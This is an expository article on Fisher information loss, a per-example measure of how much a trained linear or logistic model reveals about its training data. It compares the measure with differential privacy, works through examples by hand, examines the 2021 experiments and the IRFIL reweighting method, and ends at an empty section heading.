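# Fisher information loss: a per-example measure of what a trained model reveals about its data

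## How leakage from trained models was measured before 2021

Fisher information loss (FIL) measures, for each training example, how precisely someone who sees a trained model could estimate that example. Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten proposed it at Facebook AI Research in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (2021), but the problem it addresses is older. Training fits a model's parameters to data, so the parameters carry traces of that data. Those traces leak if the owner publishes the model, and they can also leak if outsiders only query it and study its predictions.

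Researchers sort the attacks by what the attacker wants to learn. In membership inference, the attacker has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. Learning this can be damaging in itself, for example if every patient in the set has the same disease. In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a person's record and guesses one hidden field, such as a genetic variant. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover a whole training example from the model, such as a face or a passage of text.

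*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo, Karrer and colleagues, 2022) defines membership inference and reconstruction as games. In the membership game, a coin flip decides whether a given record goes into the training set, and the attacker, who has the record and the trained model, guesses whether it was included. In the reconstruction game, the attacker has the model and every training record but one, and must estimate the missing one. The attacker is scored by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true record. Which game matters depends on the data. For phone location data, reconstruction matters more, because a phone's presence on the network is no secret but its location can expose the owner to tracking.

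### Differential privacy

The standard yardstick by 2021 was differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It applies to a randomized procedure $A$, one whose output varies from run to run on the same data. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

$$P(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(A(D') \in S) + \delta$$

for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and every set $S$ of possible outputs. Here $\varepsilon$ caps the factor by which one record can change the probability of any outcome: a value of 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.1, and a value of 2 allows about 7.4. The $\delta$ is a small additive allowance for rare outputs on which the factor alone would fail. With both at zero the output cannot depend on anybody's record, which is perfectly private and useless.

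It is hard to say how small $\varepsilon$ should be. In the coin-flip game with $\delta$ at zero, the attacker can guess correctly at most about 53% of the time when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and 88% of the time when it is 2. Guo and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh in which nearly every private training method needed an $\varepsilon$ of at least 2 to reach reasonable accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that is one of the easier tests in the field.

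Fitting a model exactly gives the same answer every time, so the randomness has to come from somewhere. The Gaussian mechanism is the usual source: compute the answer, then add normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number before release. The right $\sigma$ depends on $\Delta$, the furthest that one record can move the answer. Farokhi and Sandberg (2018), in *Ensuring Privacy with Constrained Additive Noise by Minimizing Fisher Information*, give a sufficient condition for weighted averages, which for $\delta$ below 1/2 comes to

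$$\sigma \ge \Delta \left( \frac{\sqrt{2 \ln (1/(2\delta))}}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\varepsilon}} \right).$$

(The paper has the noise variance on the left, but the units call for the standard deviation.)

Hannun and colleagues grant that differential privacy avoids a flaw of looser methods, which protect most people but leave a few exposed. Their first complaint is that it does this with a worst-case figure. The inequality has to hold for every possible dataset, so $\varepsilon$ reflects the most influential record imaginable, and a typical person in the actual data may be much safer than that. For example, someone with unusual values pulls a fitted line further than someone with typical values, but the same $\varepsilon$ applies to both.

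They also object that the guarantee concerns participation, while an attacker with the trained model can exploit whatever it reveals about a record's contents. However, if $D$ and $D'$ differ by the replacement of a record, $\varepsilon$ does limit how well anyone can tell one possible value of that record from another. This limit is a ratio of probabilities, and a further theorem is needed to determine whether an attacker could estimate a person's age to within two years or only to within twenty.

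The remaining complaint about differential privacy concerns correlation between records. The guarantee covers a change to one record while the rest stay fixed. But if three relatives share an inherited condition, changing the condition means changing three records, and the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{3\varepsilon}$. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, this raises the factor from the nominal 1.6 to about 4.5.

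Some researchers had already tried to measure leakage for individual examples. In 2020, Farhad Farokhi and Mohamed Ali Kaafar proposed an information-theoretic measure of how exposed a single example is to membership inference. Others had offered heuristics, which Hannun and colleagues consider less rigorous. A membership measure does not show how closely an attacker could estimate the record's contents.

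### Fisher information and the noisy average

Fisher information comes from the statistical problem of estimating an unknown quantity from noisy data. In privacy applications, the unknown quantity is the private record and the noisy data is the released output.

Suppose a hundred people each hold a number between 0 and 1, and a curator publishes the average of the numbers plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. An attacker knows ninety-nine of the numbers and wants the last one, $x$. The published figure $y$ is a draw from a bell curve centered on the true average, which moves by 0.01 per unit of $x$. The attacker has to estimate the center from that single draw.

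To measure how much that sliding shows, take the logarithm of the probability density of $y$ and differentiate it with respect to $x$. Statisticians call the result the score. It is far from zero when a small change in $x$ would make the observed $y$ noticeably more or less likely. Here it equals $0.01\,w/0.1^2$, where $w$ is the noise in this particular release. The score averages zero, and the average of its square is the Fisher information:

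$$\mathcal{I}(x) = \left( \frac{0.01}{0.1} \right)^2 = 0.01.$$

By the Cramér-Rao bound, the variance of any unbiased estimator is at least one divided by the Fisher information. Here that minimum is 100, a standard deviation of 10. The attacker can reach it by multiplying $y$ by 100 and subtracting the ninety-nine known numbers, which raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0.1 to 10. An estimate with that much error is useless for a number between 0 and 1. If the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001, the Fisher information would be 100 and the estimate's standard deviation would be 0.1, small enough to tell a high number from a low one.

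The bound applies only to unbiased estimators, whose average answer equals the true value, whatever that value is. An attacker who ignores $y$ and always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, which is far better than the estimate above, but the bound does not cover this guess because its average is 0.5 for every $x$.

The same release is also differentially private. One person can shift the average by at most 0.01, so $\sigma$ is ten times $\Delta$. With $\delta$ at 0.00001, the Gaussian condition holds for an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.52.

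With several unknowns, the score becomes a vector with one entry for each, and the Fisher information becomes a matrix, the expected product of that vector with its own transpose:

$$\mathcal{I}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) \, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)^{\top} \right], \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat{x}) \succeq \mathcal{I}(x)^{-1}.$$

The second expression is the general Cramér-Rao bound. Under this bound, the variance of an unbiased estimator $\hat{x}$ in any direction is at least that given by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. For an attacker who knows none of the hundred numbers, the Fisher matrix has 0.01 in every cell, so it has no inverse. No unbiased estimator of the individual numbers exists, because one published figure cannot determine a hundred unknowns. Farokhi and Sandberg avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker already knows everybody else's entry, and Hannun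 and colleagues assume the same when they assess a single record. This assumption is pessimistic, but it gives a usable figure for each person.

### Surveys and electricity meters

Survey statisticians faced the trade-off between privacy and accuracy decades before machine learning researchers did. *On Randomized Response Surveys of Binary Characteristics Using Polychotomous Response Variables* (Nayak and Adeshiyan, 2007) describes the original randomized response design, which Stanley Warner published in 1965 for questions on topics such as drug use or tax evasion. Each respondent privately draws one of two questions, "do you belong to the group?" with probability $p$ or "do you belong outside it?" with probability $1-p$, and answers truthfully without revealing which question they drew.

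If $p = 0.7$ and 40% of people say yes, the estimated share of the population in the group is $(0.4 - 0.3)/(0.7 - 0.3)$, or 25%. A yes answer raises the chance that a respondent belongs to the group from 25% to 44%, and that rise is the loss of privacy. The survey also loses precision. At these values, the variance of the estimate is eight times what it would be if everyone answered a direct question honestly.

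Anderson (1977), in *Efficiency versus protection in a general randomized response model*, applied Fisher information to randomized response. Hannun and colleagues cite the article as an early analysis of the loss of Fisher information under this technique. According to *Respondent privacy and estimation efficiency in randomized response surveys* (2013), it dealt with continuous sensitive variables and how much information the scrambled answers provide. Albers (1982), in *Simple Randomized Response Procedures with Bounded Respondent Risk for Quantitative Data*, lists Anderson among several 1970s statisticians who held that a fair comparison of designs must consider the respondent's privacy as well as the variance of the estimate.

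Fisher information was not always a measure of privacy loss in this literature. Nayak and Adeshiyan compute it about the share of the population in a group, where more is better because the survey estimates that share more precisely. They measure protection by the respondent's probability of belonging to the group given the answer. Albers instead requires that no true answer make any response more than $R$ times as likely as another true answer would, with $R$ between 2 and 10. If $R = e^{\varepsilon}$, this is the differential-privacy inequality for a single respondent with $\delta = 0$, stated twenty-four years before differential privacy was introduced.

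In Anderson's setting, the respondent protects one answer by scrambling it before handing it over. With a trained model, a curator usually holds everyone's true records, and a single set of parameters depends on all of them.

A smart electricity meter reports a household's consumption at short intervals, and software can identify individual appliances from the total. Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor (2020), in *Smart Meter Data Privacy*, warn that even infrequent readings may reveal whether anyone is at home, and sometimes a resident's religion, disability or illness. Privacy concerns delayed the Dutch roll-out in 2009 until customers could opt out. One remedy is a rechargeable battery. The meter still correctly reports what the household draws from the grid, but charging and discharging the battery masks what the appliances use.

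In *Fisher Information as a Measure of Privacy* (2017), Farokhi and Sandberg worked out how to charge a household battery so that meter readings reveal less about electricity use. They treated the household's true consumption over time as the unknown and the meter readings as the data, and looked for the charging policy that maximizes the Cramér-Rao lower bound on the electricity company's error. *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* (2018) describes the two cases they solved, one where the policy doesn't depend on consumption and one where it depends on the whole sequence, including future consumption. The battery's fixed capacity also helps explain why they wanted an alternative to differential privacy, which usually relies on Laplace or Gaussian noise that has no upper limit.

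According to the 2018 paper, the 2017 result covers only the release of every entry in a database, with noise added to each. The 2018 paper extends the method to any smooth query, including averages and variances. If the answer is a single number and the noise must stay within an interval, the noise density that minimizes Fisher information is a squared-cosine hump. If only the variance of the noise is limited, Gaussian noise is best, and Laplace noise of the same variance has twice the Fisher information. For the noisy average, switching from Gaussian to Laplace noise would raise the Fisher information from 0.01 to 0.02 and lower the smallest standard deviation from 10 to about 7.

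Differential privacy reverses this ranking and favors Laplace noise over Gaussian noise. With $\delta = 0$, Laplace noise of that size gives the noisy average an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.14, while Gaussian noise cannot satisfy the definition. Farokhi and Sandberg accept this and say that their framework both requires and guarantees less than differential privacy. They also warn that correlations between entries can make either framework break down. This warning is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper, which presents resistance to correlation as an advantage of Fisher information.

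For machine learning, where the query is the trained model, the main obstacle was calculating how far the model shifts when one field of one record changes. For an average, the formula shows this directly, but a trained model is the solution of an optimization problem, so the shift has to be derived. There was also no figure for each person. Farokhi and Sandberg minimize the trace of the Fisher matrix (the sum of its diagonal), which yields a single guarantee for the whole database. In the noisy average, the trace is 100 times 0.01, or 1, so it guarantees a variance of only 1, although each person's variance is actually 100. When some people are more exposed than others, the trace cannot be used to identify them.

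## The 2021 measure and how it compares with differential privacy

Hannun and colleagues presented their paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2021. They derived how far a trained model shifts when one record changes, and used this to calculate how much the model reveals about each person's data.

### Definition and properties

Take a training set of $n$ examples, each with $d$ features and one label, and write all $n(d+1)$ numbers as one long vector $z$. The Fisher information matrix of the released model $h$ then has one row and one column for each number. The model has a Fisher information loss of $\eta$ if

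$$\|\mathcal{I}_h(z)\|_2 \le \eta^2,$$

where the norm is the matrix's largest singular value. The figure to quote is the smallest $\eta$ that satisfies this, which is the square root of that singular value.

A Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so its singular values are its eigenvalues, and none of them exceeds $\eta^2$. The eigenvalues of the inverse are the reciprocals, so none of those is below $1/\eta^2$. By the Cramér-Rao bound, the covariance of an unbiased estimator is at least this inverse, and therefore

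$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{z}_i) \ge \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

for every number $z_i$ in the data. In the noisy average, one person's Fisher information is 0.01, so $\eta$ is 0.1 and the floor is the familiar 100.

The floor on the standard deviation, $1/\eta$, is in the units of the data. If the hidden field is an age, the floor is in years, which is easier to interpret than an $\varepsilon$. The drawback is that $\eta$ changes with the units, so recording ages in months instead of years divides it by 12. The value of $\eta$ for a whole record therefore depends on how the curator scaled the features.

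To get the FIL of one example, the curator keeps only the rows and columns of the Fisher information matrix that belong to that example and takes the norm of that submatrix. The same method works for one attribute of one person, one attribute across everybody, or any group of people. Treating all the other data as constants would give the same submatrix, so the result measures leakage to an attacker who already knows that other data.

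The figure remains valid for an attacker who knows less. Split the full matrix into a block for the target (1) and a block for the rest (2). If the inverses exist, the bound for someone who knows neither block is

$$[\mathcal{I}^{-1}]_{11} = \left( \mathcal{I}_{11} - \mathcal{I}_{12}\,\mathcal{I}_{22}^{-1}\,\mathcal{I}_{21} \right)^{-1} \succeq \mathcal{I}_{11}^{-1}.$$

The subtracted term is the information the attacker loses by having to estimate the rest as well. For example, if two fields each have a Fisher information of 1 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.5, the lower bound on the variance of an estimate of one field is 1 for an attacker who knows the other field and 1.33 for one who doesn't.

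If a curator releases several models, each with independent noise, their combined FIL is at most $\sqrt{\eta_1^2 + \dots + \eta_k^2}$. Four separate noisy averages of the same hundred numbers would have a combined $\eta$ of 0.2, and the floor on the standard deviation would fall from 10 to 5.

Like differential privacy, FIL is also closed under post-processing. A calculation on the released model cannot yield more Fisher information than the model itself contains, unless it uses the private data again. The same bound therefore applies to an attacker who has the noisy model's parameters and to one who can only query it for predictions.

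The threat model also requires that the attacker use an unbiased estimator and that the model's probability density vary smoothly with the data. Gaussian noise meets the smoothness condition, but uniform noise does not, because its density has sharp edges that move when the data change.

### Computing it for a trained model

Hannun and colleagues work with output perturbation: train the model exactly, then add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each parameter before release. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the exact parameters with respect to the data, the matrix that records how fast each parameter moves as each data value changes. The score is $J^\top$ times the noise, divided by $\sigma^2$. Since the noise has covariance $\sigma^2 I$, the expected product of the score with its own transpose is

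$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} J^\top J, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \eta = \frac{\|J\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

What remains is to find $J$ for one example $(x_i, y_i)$. Training minimizes the sum of the examples' losses $\ell$ plus a penalty $\frac{n\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on large parameters, and at the minimum the gradient of this total is zero. A small change to the example disturbs the gradient, and the parameters must move until it is zero again. The mixed second derivative of the loss, taken once in the parameters and once in the data, measures the disturbance. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives in the parameters alone, measures how the gradient responds when the parameters move. Together they give

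$$J_i = -H^{-1}\, \nabla_{x,y} \nabla_w\, \ell(w^\top x_i, y_i).$$

For linear regression with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w^\top x - y)^2$, this becomes

$$J_i = H^{-1} \left[ \,(y_i - w^\top x_i) I - x_i w^\top, \;\; x_i \,\right], \qquad H = X^\top X + n\lambda I,$$

where $X$ has the examples as its rows. The columns before the comma are for the features and the last one is for the label. An example tends to have a high FIL if the model predicts it badly, if its feature values are large, or if it lies in a direction where the other data are sparse and $H$ is small.

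Logistic regression predicts a probability $s_i$ that the label is 1, and its Jacobian has the same shape:

$$J_i = H^{-1} \left[ \,(y_i - s_i) I - s_i(1-s_i)\, x_i w^\top, \;\; x_i \,\right], \qquad H = \sum_j s_j (1-s_j)\, x_j x_j^\top + n\lambda I.$$

As a prediction becomes confident and correct, the feature columns shrink towards zero, but the label column does not. The label column is also awkward because it measures the effect of a small change in a label that can only be 0 or 1. Guo and colleagues later avoided the problem by treating the label as public and protecting only the features.

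The Hessian is the same for every example, so the curator inverts it once, in time proportional to $d^2 n$. Computing each example's matrix then takes time proportional to $d^3$. Computing the joint matrix for the whole dataset takes time proportional to $d^3 n^2$, which soon becomes impractical. With 10,000 examples and 20 features, the joint matrix has 44 billion entries.

For a single example, $J_i$ has $d$ rows but $d+1$ columns, so $J_i^\top J_i$ is always singular and has no inverse. Li and Yeh (2011), in *An Interpretation of the Moore-Penrose Generalized Inverse*, cite a theorem that no unbiased estimator with finite variance exists in this case, though some functions of the unknowns may still have one. The 2021 paper's bound uses an inverse that never exists for whole records in the paper's own setting. The lower bound of $1/\eta^2$ on variance still holds, because an attacker either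 has an unbiased estimator with at least that variance or has no unbiased estimator.

### A regression by hand

One feature and three records are enough to work through the formula. Suppose the records $(x, y)$ are $(1,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$, and fit the line $y = wx$ with no intercept and no penalty. Then $H$ is the sum of the $x^2$, which is 6, and $w$ is the sum of the $xy$ divided by 6, which is 1/3. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula for linear regression reduces to

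$$\eta = \frac{\sqrt{(y - 2wx)^2 + x^2}}{6\sigma}.$$

Keeping only one column of $J$ gives the floor for an attacker who knows the other field of the same record.

| Record | FIL of the record | Floor on the standard deviation | Floor for $x$ if $y$ is known | Floor for $y$ if $x$ is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$, each | 1.76 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 0.60 |
| $(2,0)$ | 4.01 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

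The point $(2,0)$ is more exposed because its larger $x$ gives it more pull on the line. The size of the error doesn't explain the difference, since the line misses all three points by 2/3. An attacker who knows everything else can attain the floor of 0.30 for the $y$ of $(2,0)$ by tripling the released $w$ and subtracting 1. The floor of 0.25 for the whole record is lower than either single-field floor because it refers to the most exposed combination of $x$ and $y$.

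The example also has a direction that nobody can estimate. Replacing $(2,0)$ with $(4,1)$ or $(1,-1)$ leaves $w$ at exactly 1/3. Any estimator gives the same average answer for all three records, so it can't be unbiased for all of them, however little noise the curator adds.

### Where the two accounts agree and part

In the noisy average, changing one person's number by one unit moves the result by 0.01, whatever anyone's number is. The largest possible shift is 0.1 standard deviations of the noise, and everyone's $\eta$ is also 0.1. Differential privacy and Fisher information loss agree here because the worst case is also the typical case.

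For the regression, FIL only has to describe the three records actually in the dataset, whereas differential privacy needs a limit on how far one record could move $w$ in any possible dataset. The regression has no such limit, even if $x$ and $y$ are restricted to a fixed range, because all the $x$ values could be close to zero. For example, with three records at $x = 0.01$, changing one $y$ from 0 to 1 moves $w$ by 33. Penalizing large parameters would restore a limit but reduce accuracy somewhat.

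The formal link between the accounts is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are: $\chi^2(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the average under $Q$ of $(P/Q - 1)^2$. Move one record $z$ a small distance $t$ in direction $u$ while the other records $D$ stay fixed, and compare the distributions of the released model before and after:

$$u^\top \mathcal{I}_h(z)\, u = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{1}{t^2}\, \chi^2\big( A(D \cup \{z\}) \,\big\|\, A(D \cup \{z + tu\}) \big).$$

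(Guo and colleagues leave out the division by $t^2$ when they give this formula, but without it the limit is zero.) Differential privacy also limits a divergence between two such distributions, but for changes of any size. In the noisy average, the small-change formula is close even for the largest possible change, from 0 to 1. It gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, and the actual value is 0.01005.

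Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release*, state the same link for Rényi divergence, the measure behind a popular variant of differential privacy. For a small change $t$, the divergence of order $\alpha$ is about $\frac{\alpha}{2}\mathcal{I}t^2$. They also show that Fisher information does not control the divergence for large changes. Their counterexample compares Gaussian noise with Cauchy noise, which has much heavier tails. If the Gaussian noise has $\sigma = 1$ and the Cauchy noise has a scale of 0.5, the Cauchy release has twice the Fisher information, but for a shift of 3 its order-2 divergence is 2.9, compared with 9 for the Gaussian. Ranking releases by FIL can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by differential privacy.

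### Per-instance differential privacy

Before FIL, Wang's *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017) gave each person a figure based on the actual data. It applies the inequality of differential privacy to one fixed dataset and one fixed person. The loss $\varepsilon$ then measures how well an attacker could tell a model trained with that person's data from one trained without it. The maximum of this loss over all datasets and all people is the ordinary $\varepsilon$. In a simulated regression, Wang found that the losses of people in the dataset were less than a tenth of the ordinary $\varepsilon$.

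In linear regression, removing a record shifts $w$ by the record's prediction error times a factor that grows with its leverage, a standard measure of how unusual its features are. In the example, removing a $(1,1)$ record moves $w$ by 2/15, and removing $(2,0)$ moves it by 2/3. With noise of 0.1, an attacker in the coin-flip game who knows everything else would guess correctly about 75% of the time for a $(1,1)$ record and more than 99.9% for $(2,0)$. The $(2,0)$ record is the most exposed under both accounts in this example.

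The two measures can also disagree completely. If $(2,0)$ is replaced by $(2,2)$, which lies on the line through the other two points, removing the new point leaves $w$ at 1. Its per-instance loss is therefore zero, and the attacker can only guess whether that person took part. Yet its FIL is 4.71, the highest of the three. An attacker who knows that the person took part with $x = 2$ can estimate $y$ with a standard deviation of 0.3. Wang concludes that the better a model predicts someone, the more private that person is. This is true of whether the person took part, but in this example it is false of what their data contains.

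| | Differential privacy | Per-instance differential privacy | FIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Every possible dataset | The actual dataset | The actual dataset |
| When the curator has the figure | Before training | After training | After training |
| What it limits | Detecting a change to any one record | Detecting whether one person took part | Estimating one person's data |
| Attackers covered | All | All | Unbiased only |
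| Safe to publish | Yes | No | No |

The last row follows from the use of actual data. Guo and colleagues advise keeping FIL secret, and the regression shows why. Suppose the curator tells the owner of a $(1,1)$ record the FIL of each of her fields, 0.56 for $x$ and 1.67 for $y$. The figure for $y$ is $x/(H\sigma)$, so she can work out that $H$ is 6. From the figure for $x$, she can then narrow the exact $w$ to 1/3 or 2/3, and she can usually tell which is right from the noisy release. If she also knows the other $(1,1)$ record, she can deduce, despite the noise, that the remaining person has $x^2 = 4$ and $xy = 0$.

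Per-instance losses have the same weakness, and Wang advises curators not to share them even with the people who contributed the data. In *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, Redberg and Wang (2021) describe an attacker who sees a noisy count and learns her own loss for that release. She can then narrow the true count to two candidates, such as 0 and −0.8, and pick 0 because a count must be a whole number. To counter this, Redberg and Wang add noise to the losses too, and publish a function that anyone can apply to their own data to get a bound on their loss.

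### Can bias help the attacker?

Two of the paper's claims about FIL fail a simple check against the noisy average. The paper does not contain either calculation.

Hannun and colleagues recognize that a real attacker may accept some bias, and they give a version of the bound for this case. If $\psi(z)$ is the average answer when the true value is $z$, then for a single unknown number

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{z} - z)^2\right] \ge \frac{\psi'(z)^2}{\mathcal{I}} + \left(\psi(z) - z\right)^2.$$

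With one unknown, an attacker can lower the mean squared error by accepting some bias, although the 2021 paper concludes that reducing the variance adds bias and cannot lower this error. In the noisy average, always guessing 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25, while an unbiased estimate has a mean squared error of at least 100. The inequality allows this because the guess never changes, so $\psi'$ is zero and only the squared bias remains. Averaging the unbiased estimate with 0.5 also cuts the error from 100 to about 25.

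A weaker claim is that no biased estimator beats the unbiased one at every possible value. This would be true if a single unknown number could lie anywhere on the real line, but it fails with three or more unknowns. The paper acknowledges this failure, citing the James-Stein method, which shrinks several estimates towards a common point.

An attacker who guesses 0.5 uses nothing from the release, so the guess's success isn't leakage. But because such guesses are possible, a floor of 10 on the standard deviation means that the release adds almost nothing to what the attacker could have guessed, not that the attacker will be wrong by 10.

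### Correlated records

The paper also states that FIL, unlike differential privacy, does not implicitly degrade when records are correlated. Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ people in the noisy average have the same number, and that the attacker knows this and everyone else's numbers. The average moves by $k/n$ per unit of the shared number, so the attacker can estimate that number with variance $n^2\sigma^2/k^2$. The joint Fisher matrix of the $k$ records has $1/(n^2\sigma^2)$ in every cell and a largest eigenvalue of $k/(n^2\sigma^2)$. This eigenvalue implies a variance floor of $n^2\sigma^2/k$, which is too high because it is $k$ times the attacker's actual variance.

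| Identical records among 100 | Standard deviation implied by joint FIL | Standard deviation the attacker achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |

The ordinary Cramér-Rao bound ignores constraints on the unknowns, such as knowing that the records are identical. Li and Yeh give a version that accounts for them, and it produces the $n^2\sigma^2/k^2$ above. The paper's formal argument is narrower than its claim because it bounds only the norm of the estimator's covariance matrix. The identical records meet that bound exactly, but the lower bound on each number fails.

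Differential privacy degrades at the same rate. The attacker's standard deviation shrinks by a factor of $k$, and $\varepsilon$ grows by the same factor. Farokhi and Sandberg were right to warn about both frameworks.

*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) explains what differential privacy still guarantees when entries in a database are related. In its example, Ada and her son Byron both join a survey about a genetic disease. Differential privacy limits how much Ada's entry can affect the result, whether or not the two entries are related. It does not limit to the same degree what the result reveals about Ada's health, because Byron's entry also carries information about that. The same distinction applies to FIL, which measures the effect of changing entries in the data.

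A curator who knows about the correlation can treat the shared number as the unknown, which gives the correct $\eta$ of $k/(n\sigma)$. The curator could also use this knowledge to set a differential-privacy guarantee for the whole group. Other privacy definitions include assumptions about how the data arose. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) lists several, including Pufferfish privacy and Bayesian differential privacy.

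## The 2021 experiments

Hannun and colleagues tested Fisher information loss on four public datasets, two of images and two of personal records.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Training examples | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Whether a handwritten digit is 0 or 1 | 12,665 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 (small color photographs) | Whether a picture shows a plane or a car | 10,000 | 20 |
| IWPC (medical records) | A patient's stable dose of warfarin, a blood thinner | 80% of 4,819 patients | 14 |
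| UCI Adult (census records) | Whether income is above $50,000 | 30,162 | 86 |

All the models are linear or logistic regressions. Their training problems are convex with a single best solution, and their Hessians are small enough to invert. Neural networks lack these properties, and the paper leaves them to future work.

The image datasets have 20 features because the researchers reduced each image to its top 20 principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. An image's η therefore measures what the model reveals about those 20 numbers, not the pixels. The paper's code, Facebook's *Fisher Information Loss*, computes the components from the training images but treats them as fixed, so η leaves out anything the components themselves reveal about those images.

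For the images, the paper reports η at a noise level of σ = 1. The averages range from 0.024 to 0.32, so the lower bound on an unbiased attacker's standard deviation ranges from about 3 to 42. Each feature can vary by at most 2 after scaling, so a typical image is well protected at this noise level. The η values are more useful for comparing examples.

### Which examples leak most

On MNIST, the images with the lowest η are very typical handwritten 1s, and 0s have a higher average η than 1s. On CIFAR-10, images of small planes against a blue sky have the lowest η, and cars have a higher average η than planes. In both datasets, the images with the highest η are much more idiosyncratic. This fits the formula, which gives a high η to examples in directions where the other data are sparse.

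The ranking also depends on the model. The 100 images with the highest η under linear regression and the 100 with the highest η under logistic regression have 24 images in common on MNIST and 34 on CIFAR-10. Chance would give about one, so the rankings are related, but most of the 100 most exposed images are different when the curator switches models.

These counts are in some doubt because the released script compares the top 500 images under each model but prints the result as a number out of 100. If the published counts came from that version, they would be barely above the overlap expected by chance, which for the top 500 is about 20 images on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10.

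Computing η takes more work than computing an example's loss, so the researchers tested whether the loss or the size of its gradient could be used instead. They plotted η against each measure for 2,000 random MNIST images under linear regression. η was correlated with both, and images with a low η always had a low loss. But high values of η occurred at every level of loss and gradient size. Flagging only the high-loss images would therefore mostly select exposed ones, but would miss many other exposed images.

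Both findings agree with the formula for linear regression. A large prediction error raises η, but an example that the model fits perfectly can still be exposed through its label, as the point $(2,2)$ is in the regression worked by hand.

### Equalizing FIL across examples

The paper's algorithm for giving everyone the same η is iteratively reweighted Fisher information loss (IRFIL). It gives less weight in training to the examples that leak most:

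1. Give every example a weight of 1.
2. Train the model on the weighted losses.
3. Compute η for each example.
4. Divide each example's weight by its η.
5. Rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of examples.
6. Repeat from step 2, then add noise to the final model and release it.

An example's η contains its current weight as a factor, so step 4 cancels the old weight and sets a new one from the current model. If all the η values are equal, the weights stop changing. Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2022), in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information (Extended Abstract)*, compare this to iteratively reweighted least squares, an older fitting method that often converges quickly in practice, although its theoretical speed is hard to derive. They found in experiments that the η values became equal after a few rounds without any tuning, but they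 have no theory of when this happens.

| Data and model | Mean η before (± standard deviation) | Mean η after | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 0.040 ± 0.014 | 0.047 ± 0.000 | 100% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, logistic | 0.027 ± 0.012 | 0.024 ± 0.000 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, linear | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 0.30 ± 0.00 | 79.8% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10, logistic | 0.32 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.00 | 79.9% | 79.1% |

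Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every case. The mean η rose for linear regression and fell for logistic regression. Even where the mean fell, the examples that had been safest became more exposed. Under logistic regression, η for a CIFAR-10 image one standard deviation below the mean rose from 0.17 to 0.25.

The released code measures these accuracies before adding noise, so they reflect only the accuracy lost to reweighting. A model released with the σ = 1 noise assumed in the η columns may be less accurate.

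### The weights depend on the data

To compute η for a reweighted model, the paper multiplies the example's Jacobian by its weight $\omega_i$ and uses a weighted Hessian:

$$J_i = -\omega_i H_\omega^{-1}\, \nabla_{x,y}\nabla_w \ell_i, \qquad H_\omega = \sum_j \omega_j \nabla_w^2 \ell_j + n\lambda I.$$

(The paper prints $H_\omega$ as an $n \times n$ matrix times a $d \times d$ one, which is impossible unless $n = d$. The released code uses the sum above.)

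Hannun and colleagues call this "a straightforward application of the chain rule", but it treats the weights as constants. IRFIL computes the weights from the data, so changing an example also changes the weights, and the complete derivative has another term:

$$J_i^{\text{full}} = J_i - H_\omega^{-1} \sum_j \nabla_w \ell_j \, \frac{\partial \omega_j}{\partial (x_i, y_i)}.$$

In the three-record regression, with records $(1,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$ and σ = 0.1, IRFIL converges to a weight of 1.29 for each $(1,1)$ and 0.42 for $(2,0)$. These weights raise the slope of the line from 0.33 to 0.61.

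| Record | FIL before IRFIL | FIL after, with weights held fixed | FIL after, with weights allowed to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$, each | 1.76 | 3.10 | 4.49 |
| $(2,0)$ | 4.01 | 3.10 | 2.12 |

The paper's formula gives all three records equal exposure. The complete derivative gives the $(1,1)$ records more than twice the exposure of the $(2,0)$ record, which reverses the original order.

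Three records are an extreme case, but a large dataset does not by itself make the missing term negligible, because each example's weight still depends on that example's values. The term shrinks when the model fits well, because the gradients $\nabla_w \ell_j$ are then small, so it probably matters less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, where the models misclassify about a fifth of the test images. The paper's zero standard deviations are for FIL computed with the example weights held fixed, and the true FIL of the reweighted models may still vary between examples.

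### Attribute inference attacks

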